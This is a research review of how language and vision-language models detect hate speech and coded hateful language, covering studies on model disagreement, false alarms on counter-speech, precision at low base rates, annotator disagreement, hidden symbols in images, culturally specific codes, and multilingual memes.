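The same definition of hate speech can raise one model's false-alarm rate and lower another's. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, tested two small open models on 3,728 HateCheck cases under seven definitions. With a definition based on Croatian criminal law, Llama 3 8B flagged 47% of the harmless cases, its highest rate under any of the seven, and missed 2% of the hateful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 21% of the harmless cases, its lowest rate, and missed 18% of the hateful ones. An operator who writes a new policy therefore has to test it on the model that will apply it.

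### One sentence, seven systems

Platforms also choose which system to use. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models, and Perspective. They used templates to build more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Most of the sentences were hateful, and the hateful ones were the same for every group, so the researchers could compare systems and groups directly.

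On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores across all the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The table gives six systems' averages for two of the groups.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
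| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The systems differ in whom they protect as well as in how strict they are. OpenAI's service comes second for Christians but last for "woke people". If the systems differed only in strictness, their order would be the same in both columns.

Two systems can score the same text differently and still give the same verdict, because each has its own cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text above about 0.63. OpenAI's average of 0.42 for "woke people" is close to its cut-off, while Mistral's average is far above its own. The general language models had no fixed cut-off, and the score at which they began to call a sentence hate speech varied from group to group.

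The systems disagreed most about sentences that combined praise with a slur or praised a hate group. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. When sentences praised members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service scored them above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored them at about 0.03. A person could defend either verdict on praise for the Klan, because it contains no insult but few people would say it innocently.

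The study had no human labels for comparison, so it can't show which system was right. Fasching and Lelkes also say that their templates can't reproduce coded language. If systems disagree this much about open hostility, they may well disagree more about coded hostility, but the size of that disagreement can't be estimated from these results.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

People who answer hate speech often have to repeat it. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. For example, someone who writes that the stereotype of Jewish greed goes back to the Middle Ages mentions the stereotype without using it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful statements with expert replies and checked how often detectors flagged the replies. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them,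 and GPT-4 8.9%.

GPT-4's errors could be traced to confusing the use of offending words with their mention. Gligorić and colleagues asked it separately whether each reply, including some that answered misinformation, used the words or only mentioned them. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified on this question, but only 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. Prompts that taught the distinction significantly reduced the errors.

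Smaller models can do much worse. In Dragomir's tests, Llama 3 8B correctly judged as not hateful between 3% and 34% of the replies that quoted hate speech in order to reject it, depending on which of seven definitions of hate speech was used. Random guessing would have gotten half right. The model misjudged 355 cases under all seven definitions, and more than half of them were counter-speech. The models often flagged a sentence that says calling women cockroaches is a horrible thing to do. Dragomir concludes that the models often respond to hateful expressions more than to hateful meaning. Llama also often misjudged reclaimed slurs, getting 38% to 65% of them right.

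News reports and quotations cause both misses and false alarms. Patel and colleagues read 260 tweets that all eight of their models had got wrong in the same way. A quarter were quotations or news reports, and most of the shared misses fell into this group. Most of the shared false alarms were tweets with offensive language or stereotypes that weren't antisemitic under the IHRA definition. The models also flagged a sarcastic tweet that mocked the idea of George Soros controlling all Jews. Models mistook a misspelling of "likes" and the nickname of the baseball player Kiké Hernández for a slur.

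Some of these tweets may have been impossible to judge from the text alone. The annotators could look at images, links and replies, but the models received only the text. In some of the misses, the model's output included a request for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that it was needed.

Testing a model only on easy harmless examples can hide its tendency to raise false alarms. GPT-4o raised none on the synthetic reports about Jewish life. Halevy and colleagues then gave it 224 real articles from student newspapers, chosen with keywords such as "Jews", "Israel" and "Gaza". Experts had found that 19 of them (8.5%) reported an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o had a recall of 53% and a precision of 27%, which works out to 10 incidents found and 27 false alarms. Articles about protests and lawsuits are much easier to mistake for reports of antisemitic incidents than an article about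 a dance class is.

Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that some dog whistles began in the speech of the group they target. "Goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew, became a signal among antisemites, and "baby mama" came from African American English before others used it as a racist code. A system that learns these words as warning signs will flag Jewish and Black speakers who use them in their ordinary sense.

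A detector can also recognize coded language correctly but wrongly judge it harmful when people write in code to escape persecution or censorship. Suppose a gay man uses a coded phrase to find friends in a country that punishes homosexuality. He has harmed nobody, but a test that only checks whether the detector recognizes code would count flagging his post as a success. The usual error counts also treat all false alarms alike, even though this man could be imprisoned if the authorities ran the same software, whereas a ham radio operator who signs off with 88 might only have a post removed.

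### Why most flags can be wrong

In the earlier example, 1 in 20 posts containing "88" used the number as code. Suppose instead that 1 in 500 do, and that a detector catches 90% of the coded posts and flags 2% of the ordinary ones. All three inputs are invented.

Out of 10,000 posts containing "88", 20 are coded and the detector catches 18 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200. Only 18 of its 218 flags are right, which is about 8%. In general, if π is the share of posts that are coded, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

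precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the table, the detector stays the same and only the frequency of coded wording changes, from half of the examples, as in a balanced benchmark, to 1 in 500.

| Share of posts that are coded | Coded posts caught per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
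| 1 in 500 | 18 | 200 | 8% |

If 1 in 500 posts is coded, better recall would hardly help. Even if a detector caught all 20 coded posts, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%.

Another option is to run a second check on every flagged post. If the second check had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated, about 80% of the posts flagged by both would be coded, though recall would drop to 81%. But mistakes are often related. Patel and colleagues found hundreds of tweets that eight models all got wrong in the same way, and a second model that also misreads quotations would remove few of the false alarms they cause. A check that uses different information, such as the account's history or a human reader's knowledge of the community, is more likely to catch them.

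Tests on real streams of posts show the same problem for hate speech in general. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached high recall on tweets only at very low precision. Raising the cut-off didn't solve this. Among the 0.5% of tweets that models scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were merely offensive, containing profanity or aggression but no attack on a protected group.

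Platforms can use the scores to decide what human moderators read first, which makes low precision less of a problem. But *HateDay* (2024), which used a dataset representative of one day on Twitter, calculated that if moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets that a detector flagged, they would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Neither study examines coded posts separately. Those would probably be harder to find because they are rarer and look more like other posts.

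### When informed annotators disagree

All these error rates depend on someone's label. Sometimes two annotators disagree because only one of them knows the code, and a glossary or an expert can settle that. But two people can both know the history of "cosmopolitan" and still disagree about whether Josh Hawley's speech drew on it. Experts on antisemitism also disagree about when hostility to Israel counts as antisemitic, which is why the IHRA's examples are controversial.

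Halevy and colleagues kept only types of incident that are antisemitic under both the IHRA definition and a rival one, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism. They left out entries that AMCHA had labelled only with its categories for anti-Israel sentiment. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but the results provide little evidence about the cases on which informed people disagree.

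Even an uncontroversial incident can have a debatable label. AMCHA sorts incidents into antisemitic expression and the targeting of Jewish students and staff. When both apply, it uses only the targeting label, so it files swastika graffiti on a fence post under targeting. GPT-4o labeled the graffiti as expression, which counted as a mistake, though Halevy and colleagues accept that this may not be the model's error.

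The first argument for a single standard is fairness to the people who post. They need to know the rule in advance, two people who post the same sentence should get the same result, and anyone who appeals a decision needs a standard to cite. Lelkes complains, in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, that private companies decide what people may say in public "without any consistent standard". A fixed standard also helps researchers. Patel and colleagues could identify their models' errors because the annotators had all used the same published definition, whatever its faults.

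The case for keeping the disagreement is that harm depends partly on the reader. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that the same toxic content can drive some people away and draw others in. They argue that Perspective's definition treated readers' reactions as a property of the text, and that the developers of any successor should state for whom its definition holds. The argument is especially strong for dog whistles, because a single label can reflect only one audience's reading.

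The choice also changes what a classifier learns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six out of ten informed annotators call a post coded and hostile. Under a majority rule the label is 1, and training pushes the score toward 1, as if everyone had agreed. If the developer keeps the split instead, the usual training loss for a score *p* is

L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The score now carries the annotators' doubt, and a platform could send such posts to a human while removing only those above, say, 0.9. It still has to choose the cut-offs, but it makes that choice openly instead of leaving it to a majority vote that nobody sees.

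Split labels work only if the annotators know the code. If only two out of ten know it and both recognize it, the label is 0.2, which records the other eight annotators' ignorance as disagreement.

More specific labels can reduce disagreement among annotators before their scores are averaged. Halevy and colleagues argue that annotators disagree less about concrete kinds of harm than about whether a broad word such as "hateful" applies. For coded language, annotators could judge separately whether a term has a documented hostile meaning, whether the writer seems to intend it, and whether the policy forbids that use. People who disagree about Hawley might differ only on his intent.

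A platform needs a single published rule for removal, because it can't both leave a post up to satisfy some readers and take it down to satisfy others. A test set can leave the choice of rule open by recording each annotator's answer and what that annotator knew about the code. A platform with a different rule can then recalculate the misses and false alarms.

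## Symbols and scenes in images

A vision-language model can miss an "88" in an image, whereas a language model can't miss one in a post because it receives every character. If a photograph shows a man in a shirt with that number on the back, the vision-language model may fail to detect the number because it is small or the shirt is creased. It may detect the number but not recognize it as a neo-Nazi code. Or it may recognize the code but misinterpret the scene, either by flagging a photograph of a racing fan or by allowing one of a neo-Nazi rally.

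Better image processing helps when a model fails to identify what a picture shows, a glossary or further training helps when it identifies a symbol but not its meaning, and a clearer rule or more context helps when it misjudges the harm. As with text, an evaluator can ask a model what a symbol means before asking for a verdict, but must first ask what the picture shows. Most researchers record only the verdict, so readers have to infer the cause of a failure by comparing test conditions.

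### Failing to see the symbol

Optical illusions make it possible to test seeing a message separately from knowing what it means. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a damaged building, in which a hateful word or symbol becomes clear when the viewer steps back. The 1,571 pictures are based on 62 messages (23 words and 39 images of symbols). Annotators noticed the message at once in 1,031 pictures but needed help, such as a blurred or shrunken copy, with the other 540.

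The researchers also showed the systems the same 62 messages without hiding them. If a system flags a symbol when it is plain but passes it when it is hidden, the system has failed to detect the hidden symbol. The table gives the share of messages that each system flagged, for four of the 15 systems.

| System | Plain words | Hidden words | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open classifier) | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
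| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9% | 1.0% | 82.1% | 1.7% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |

Q16 did best on the hidden messages but still missed at least three-quarters of them. Gemini 2 flagged nearly nine in ten plain messages and fewer than one in twenty hidden ones, although two of its three prompts included instructions to look for hidden patterns. SafeSearch missed most of the plain messages too, so its low scores on the hidden ones are weak evidence of whether it could detect them.

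Qu and colleagues also hid single digits in 260 pictures and asked the vision-language models what they saw. Recognizing a digit requires no knowledge of hate groups and gives a model no reason to refuse, but the best model, Gemini 2, identified only 9.5% of the digits. Blurring the hateful pictures and then adjusting their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%. Blurring can't teach a model what a symbol means, so GPT-4o must already have known many of the symbols it had missed. The comparison included only hateful pictures, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones GPT-4o would flag after the same changes.

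The researchers trace the problem to the vision encoder, the part of the system that converts a picture into numbers. They examined CLIP, an encoder that several of the tested systems use, and found that it grouped the pictures by scene, regardless of the message they contained. *SemVink* (2025) describes a similar weakness. Models recognized between 0% and 5.36% of the words and objects hidden in pictures at normal size, and far more when the pictures were shrunk.

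Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on pictures that are unusually hard to read. A number on a shirt is much easier to see than a shape spread across a whole scene, so these figures don't indicate how often models overlook ordinary symbols.

### Failing to know the symbol: how CuRSE-Bench works

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tests on a large scale whether AI judges recognize local codes in visual scenes. Each of its prompts for image generators describes an everyday scene that looks harmless to most people but has a hostile or offensive meaning in one region. In one, a cyclist wears a race jersey with the number 1488. In another, a tourist smiles at the camera while making a two-finger gesture with the back of the hand outward, which is an insult in part of Europe.

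The researchers built the set in three stages:

1. They collected documented meanings from sources such as the ADL's catalogue, German government reports and Indian case law. A language model drafted each entry. The entry needed two independent sources, had to be something a camera could capture, and had to look unremarkable to outsiders. Two student researchers per region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked every entry, and both had to accept it. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73.
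2. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, turned the 1,452 accepted meanings into scenes, with about seven prompts for each meaning. It also checked that the prompts didn't give the meaning away.
3. Student researchers picked out the prompts they considered harmful in the target region, and at least one native speaker then reviewed every prompt they had picked. The 26 native speakers at this stage were volunteers from outside the research team.

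This produced 10,709 culture-specific prompts covering six regions and ten kinds of harm. The researchers added 2,648 controls, all of which are openly harmful scenes, such as a robber pointing a handgun at a shop clerk.

Native speakers checked every prompt, so the labels have better support than most glossary entries. But one Brazilian and one Argentine covered all of South America, and the reviewers saw only prompts that others had already judged harmful, which may have made them more likely to agree. Jang and colleagues call their labels for folk saints such as Santa Muerte provisional. Criminals have adopted these figures, but many law-abiding people also venerate them.

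### What the seven judges scored

The main experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in seven roles. In six of them, the prompt cast the model as a cultural anthropologist specializing in one region and gave it a paragraph about that region's history, norms, taboos and codes. In the seventh, the baseline, the prompt told the model that it had no particular cultural background and should rely on widely shared knowledge. In each role, the model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly a scene was an example of a named harm, such as hate or religious offence.

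| Prompts | Judge for the target region | Baseline judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific | 7.74 | 6.92 | +0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

Prompts based on the same meaning are near-paraphrases, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. Jang and colleagues also averaged the scores within 1,410 groups of related prompts. The gap was still 0.80, and it was positive in 74% of the groups.

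The gap between the regional judges' scores and the baseline judge's was widest for North American prompts, at 1.25 points, and narrowest for European ones, at 0.55. The researchers attribute the narrow European gap to the set's many far-right codes that are documented worldwide, which the baseline judge recognized without help. Political codes had the largest gaps, reaching about 2.2 points in East Asia. For fraud and self-harm, the regional judges gave slightly lower scores than the baseline.

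The comparison with the controls is less clean than the overall result suggests. More than half of the controls show fraud, self-harm or disturbing scenes, for which regional knowledge made little difference in the culture-specific set either, and political and religious harm have no controls. Comparing prompts about the same harm is fairer. For hate, the gap was 0.99 on the culture-specific prompts and −0.24 on the controls, which supports the researchers' interpretation, although there were only 112 hate controls. For sexual harm, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.70, so most of the 0.90 gap has nothing to do with hidden meanings.

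### Knowledge or an instruction to look harder?

Unlike the baseline, the regional judges were also told to look for hidden meanings, which alone might have raised their scores. To test this, Jang and colleagues had the East Asian judge rescore the East Asian prompts with different paragraphs of regional knowledge. Its average score was 7.67 with the East Asian paragraph, 7.45 with no paragraph and 7.16 with the European one.

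The paragraph's content matters, and the instruction to look harder doesn't explain everything. Both paragraphs gave that instruction, but while the East Asian one worked, the European one lowered the scores, probably because it directed the judge to symbols that weren't in the scene.

But the test also suggests that correct knowledge contributes less than the main result implies. The correct paragraph raised scores by only 0.22 points over no paragraph, while the East Asian gap in the main experiment was 0.95. More than half of the 0.51-point difference between the correct and wrong paragraphs came from the wrong one lowering scores. It lowered scores on the controls too, and subtracting that effect leaves a difference of 0.30. The researchers say the three prompts were identical except for the knowledge paragraph. If so, the judge with no paragraph was still told to look for hidden meanings,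 and that instruction may account for much of the 0.95.

A pilot with 120 prompts points the same way. In one version, the researchers told all the judges to consider coded and culturally specific forms of harm, and also reminded the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The gap was −0.10 in that version and 0.59 in the version without either sentence, which the researchers chose for the main experiment. They argue that mentioning coded forms gives the baseline judge the method for decoding them. Adding that one sentence might achieve much of what the anthropologist persona does, but the pilot can't confirm this because the reminder also lowered the regional scores.

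The knowledge paragraph also worked partly as a glossary, since about a third of the culture-specific prompts matched a code, case or theme in their region's paragraph. Without those prompts, the overall gap falls to 0.63, and the European gap falls from 0.55 to 0.25.

### Results from eight other models

Jang and colleagues repeated the East Asian comparison with eight other models, using a simpler persona. The table shows how much the persona raised each model's average score.

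| Judge model | Culture-specific prompts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.53 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.44 | +0.31 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | +0.58 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.58 | +0.25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +0.53 | +0.13 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | +0.82 | +0.18 |

Seven of the eight models gave clearly higher scores to the culture-specific prompts when they had the persona, so the effect isn't limited to one model. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, which may have too little information about the codes for a persona to help. But those seven also gave higher scores to the controls. For the larger Qwen model and both Llama models, the rise on the controls was more than half as large as that on the culture-specific prompts. The persona made these models score more harshly in general, as well as making them more sensitive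 to local codes. Gemini-3.5-Flash's results were closest to the pattern in the main experiment.

### The filters that let 96.3% through

Jang and colleagues also ran a subset of the culture-specific prompts through five image generators (four versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev). One filter screened the prompt and another screened the resulting image. On average, 96.3% of the prompts passed both.

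This result is weaker evidence of a cultural blind spot than it appears, because the filters performed poorly in general. Between 84% and 91% of the openly harmful controls also passed, depending on the generator, and the pass rates for coded and overt scenes differed by only about eight percentage points. The researchers tested the Stable Diffusion image filter separately and concluded that it is essentially a detector of sexual content. Such a filter would pass a picture of a swastika as readily as one of a coded number.

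Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls. Meta designed it to screen conversations, so this was an unusual use. It blocked only 37.1% of the religious prompts, its lowest rate for any kind of culture-specific harm. Jang and colleagues attribute the low rate to harm that lies entirely in a symbol, but there were no religious controls to test whether Llama Guard would have caught open religious hostility more often.

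### What follows for the claim of a blind spot

The judges in the main experiment read text descriptions instead of looking at images. A language model produced each description by breaking the prompt into a subject, an object, a situation, clothing and a setting. If the scene contained a jersey with the number 1488, the description could include that detail. The experiment therefore tests how judges interpret a symbol that has already been identified for them.

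The researchers also ran the judges on images made from the prompts, but they report image scores only for a side experiment. It used 132 images of South Asian scenes, divided among five versions of their method. For the full version, judges for the target region rated offensiveness at 7.50 on average, and judges for other regions rated it at 3.10. That difference is far larger than any in the main experiment, but the side experiment used few images and no baseline judge.

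The judges were also told which harm to rate. Moderation systems usually aren't, so Jang and colleagues argue that their result understates what an uninformed judge would miss. They may be right, but telling the judges could also have raised every score. A judge that saw nothing wrong with the supposedly innocent-looking scenes should have scored them near zero. The baseline judge gave them 6.92, slightly more than it gave the openly harmful controls, and judges for the wrong regions gave them averages between 6.0 and 7.5.

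Some of these high scores probably reflect codes that the model recognized, and others may reflect the model agreeing with what the question suggested. Harmless scenes, such as a jersey numbered 1487 or a ham radio operator's card with an 88 on it, would have helped tell the two apart. Without them, the benchmark also can't measure false alarms, which the regional judges might raise more often than the baseline does.

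All seven judges were also the same language model, so the baseline had the same training as the anthropologists. Its prompt told it to rely on general knowledge, and its lower scores don't show that it had never learned the codes. No native speakers rated the scenes on the same scale, so nobody knows whether 7.74 is closer than 6.92 to the rating people in the region would give.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that, without regional instructions, an AI judge tends to underrate coded harm by a little under one point out of ten, and by more for political and hateful codes. How much this matters depends on the platform's cut-off. A platform that acts on scores above 7.5 would flag only one of two scenes with the average scores, while a platform that acts on scores above 5 would flag both.

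### Failing to judge the scene

Memes are a good test of judgment because a picture and a caption that are harmless separately can be hateful together. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons four older models gave for their verdicts on 500 English-language memes, half of them hateful.

One meme pairs the caption "family trip in Mexico" with a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Qwen2-7B correctly described a border patrol agent with a group of people who were probably immigrants, but it misjudged the caption as humorous or ironic and did not flag the meme as harmful. Claude 3 Haiku did not flag it either, but its explanation mentioned only a family trip, so it may not have processed the picture at all.

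A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. LLaVA-7B flagged a misogynistic meme because of a phrase that doesn't appear in it. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme about Black children because of the neutral wording of a common template, and ignored the remark that made the meme hateful. Both verdicts count as correct in an accuracy score. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku also flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish".

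GPT-4o mini had the best scores, finding 51% of the hateful memes without examples and 57% with three. Its F1 scores were 0.59 and 0.62, both below the 0.67 that flagging every meme would have given. Qwen2-7B was right about 70% of the time when it flagged a meme, but it found only a third of the hateful ones. These models are too old to represent current systems, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. The examples still show how differently two models can arrive at the same answer.

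### Arabic memes that models read correctly and still passed

In *AHA-MEMES*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X. Three native speakers labelled 5,000 memes, 1,850 of them as hateful, with very high agreement (0.91 after correction for chance). They counted a meme as hateful only if it attacked people for a protected characteristic such as religion, sex or nationality. The table gives results for a test set of 1,000 memes. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful memes.

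| System | Hateful memes found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on the memes | 65.6% | 0.768 |
| Trained text and image encoders combined | 65.0% | 0.730 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, no examples | 45.7% | 0.711 |
| Trained text encoder alone | 59.6% | 0.709 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, five similar examples | 45.4% | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no examples | 31.8% | 0.643 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 28.2% | 0.628 |
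| Gemini-3.5-Flash, no examples | 10.4% | 0.499 |

Without examples or further training, every model in the table missed more than half of the hateful memes. Kmainasi and colleagues examined Gemini-2.5-Pro's misses. The model had identified the picture template and read the dialect correctly, but it treated implied attacks on religious groups or women as humour or satire. Its false alarms were mostly rude jokes in dialect that the annotators didn't consider hateful. The researchers conclude that the hardest part was deciding whether an implied attack counts as hate.

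That conclusion rests on a reading of one model's explanations, and the researchers don't report how many errors fit it. But the effect of fine-tuning is consistent with it. Training on 3,500 labelled memes doubled the share of hateful memes that Qwen3-VL-8B detected. The researchers left the part of the model that processes images unchanged, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the model. The model may have learned what the annotators counted as hateful, or it may have learned unfamiliar references and vocabulary.

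The trained text encoder, which never received the pictures, did about as well overall as Gemini-2.5-Pro. Much of the evidence in these memes is therefore in the words. The researchers had discarded memes without readable text, so the results are weak evidence about symbols that appear without a caption.

### The same models across six languages

In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared seven general models on existing collections of Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish memes. With English instructions and no examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest average macro-F1, 0.66. GPT-4o mini had 0.62, Llama 4 Maverick 0.57 and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B 0.52.

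The scores by language don't clearly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models favour Western norms. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.76 on the Arabic memes and 0.65 on the English ones, but the collections differ so much in topics and labels that the comparison is weak evidence either way. The German collection contains only 179 memes, and the researchers say its source, Multi3Hate, consists of English memes with translated text, so it tests the German language more than German culture. People from different cultures also disagree with each other. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from five countries gave the same label to only 74% of memes.

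The researchers also recommend writing the instructions in the language of the meme. Their averages only partly support this, since five of the seven models did worse with such instructions when given no examples.

| Model and instructions | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, English | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, Arabic | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini, Arabic with examples | 10% | 36% |
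| Gemini-2.5-Flash, English | 4% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Arabic | 2% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Arabic with examples | 4% | 33% |

With Arabic instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged more than half of the harmless memes. Wang and colleagues found that it reacted to individual slang or aggressive words even when the meme was sarcastic or harmless. Giving it one example of each label that native speakers had chosen as typical removed most of the false alarms, but the model then missed five times as many hateful memes. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same examples reduced misses and barely changed false alarms.

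Examples can also mislead a model. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, LLaVA-7B recognized Nazi soldiers in a meme about the Holocaust when given no examples. After seeing three labelled memes on other subjects, it described the soldiers as people from a past era and did not flag the meme as harmful.

Platforms often translate foreign posts into English before checking them. When Wang and colleagues translated the captions with Google Translate, detection got worse for all the models. They left any words inside the pictures untranslated, so some of the drop may come from mixing two languages. But translation alone could explain the error in one of their examples, an Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel in which one partner complains, "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers understand this as a harmless exaggeration, meaning roughly that the partner has put them off dating. The English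 version triggered a false alarm because it combines "hate" with a protected group.

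## How codes change, and how new ones are found

New codes can appear after a moderation system has been trained. "Jogger" became a racist code in 2020, after the fatal shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. A model trained a year earlier on every code then in use could still have classified the word as an ordinary term for a person who jogs.

A code usually begins in a small group whose members give a word or number a second meaning. It spreads when people use it in places where fewer readers share the group's views. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) describes antisemitic coinages that move from 4chan and other forums into mainstream talk with their in-group meaning intact. Once outsiders learn the meaning from a news report, a glossary or an opponent's accusation, the code no longer protects the people who use it. They may drop it or keep using it as an open insult.

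Many codes don't follow this path neatly. People have explained the antisemitic use of "cosmopolitan" for decades, but a speaker can still deny intending it because the word still has its ordinary meaning. Other codes change their hidden meaning while they are in use. Kruk and colleagues found terms whose hidden meaning differed from the one in the glossary, such as "terrorist" for liberals. These terms appeared far more often in informal posts than in formal speech.

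### A century of speeches in Congress

Mendelsohn and colleagues measured the share of speeches in the US Congressional Record from 1920 to 2020 that contained at least one racist code from their glossary. The share began to rise in the civil rights era, after the Supreme Court ordered the integration of public schools in 1954. It kept rising from the 1970s through the 1990s and has fluctuated at a high level since. This fits the usual account of the Republican Southern Strategy, in which politicians turned to coded appeals to white Southern voters once open racism had become unacceptable.

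The researchers also looked at who used five of the terms. They placed speakers on DW-NOMINATE, a liberal-conservative scale that uses roll-call votes to put members of Congress who vote alike close together. The average user of "property rights" became more conservative from the 1960s onward. For "welfare reform", the same shift began only in the 1990s. Mendelsohn and colleagues take this as a sign that the two phrases became dog whistles at different times.

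By contrast, the name "Willie Horton" shifted from conservative to more liberal speakers. In 1988, when the Bush campaign was using Horton's crimes against Michael Dukakis, the members of Congress who mentioned the name were extremely conservative. Soon after critics called an advertisement about Horton racist, the average speaker who mentioned him was much more liberal. Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name had stopped working as a dog whistle. They don't say why liberals took it up, but liberals were probably attacking the advertisement. If so, a detector that still flagged "Willie Horton" in the 1990s would mostly have flagged people criticizing the dog whistle.

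An important weakness of the study, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they searched for the terms as strings of text and did not separate coded uses from literal ones. A senator who says "property rights" while defending a rancher counts the same as one who uses the phrase as code, and "welfare reform" was bound to be common in the 1990s, when Congress was debating a welfare reform bill. The glossary is also recent, so it probably lacks codes from the 1920s that have since died out, which would make the early counts too low. And because the two parties' voting records have moved apart since the 1970s, the average user of any phrase popular with Republicans would look more conservative over time, even if the phrase's meaning stayed the same. Mendelsohn and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the glossary and make no new historical claims.

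### Words that gained a hateful meaning

Researchers need a record that lists each meaning separately so that they don't mix them up. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) built one for English words that have both a harmless and a hateful sense. They started with nine existing lists of abusive terms and narrowed them down.

| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Combine the nine lists | 21,263 |
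| Keep singular base forms that have a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with both a neutral and an offensive sense that occur in old and modern texts | 2,503 |
| Have a language model judge the definitions without seeing the word | 522 |
| Have two stronger models look for a change between eras | 23 |
| Check by hand | 19 |

The researchers hid the words in the fourth step because language models tend to assume that a word offensive today was always offensive. In the fifth step, they asked two Gemini 3 models to play an early 20th-century linguist and, separately, a modern one. Each linguist picked the words that were hateful in their own time. A word that only one linguist picked became a candidate.

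The finished lexicon lists 117 senses for the 19 words, 73 of them neutral and 44 derogatory or hateful. Some words for physical things, such as "snowflake", became insults for people. Some names and occupations, such as "karen", became stereotypes, and some technical descriptions, such as "inbred", became terms of contempt.

Franzese and colleagues compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums. Fifteen of the 19 words appeared more often in the newspapers. "Swine", for example, appeared 37,265 times there and 237 times in the posts. The researchers say these counts confirm that the harmless meanings survive alongside the hateful ones, but the counts don't separate the two meanings, and a newspaper from 1900 can't show how people use a word now. Their final check provides better evidence, because they read up to ten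 uses of each word from each collection by hand.

The lexicon can't show when most of the words changed, because neither collection covers 1965 to 2000. Every word moved from neutral to hateful, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed abuse and extremist forums are full of it. The collections gave little chance of finding a slur that had moved the other way because its targets had reclaimed it.

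The language models were also inconsistent. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates on average, and runs of the two models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs from each model and kept the words that appeared in both pools. The final list included all five words they had chosen in advance as clear examples, but five easy cases are weak evidence that the procedure missed few words.

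Most of the words in HALTT are open insults, so the lexicon mainly documents the end of the process. Franzese and colleagues suggest using it to test whether moderation systems wrongly flag harmless uses, such as "snowflakes" in a weather report, but they haven't run that test.

### Do fixed benchmarks predict how models handle change?

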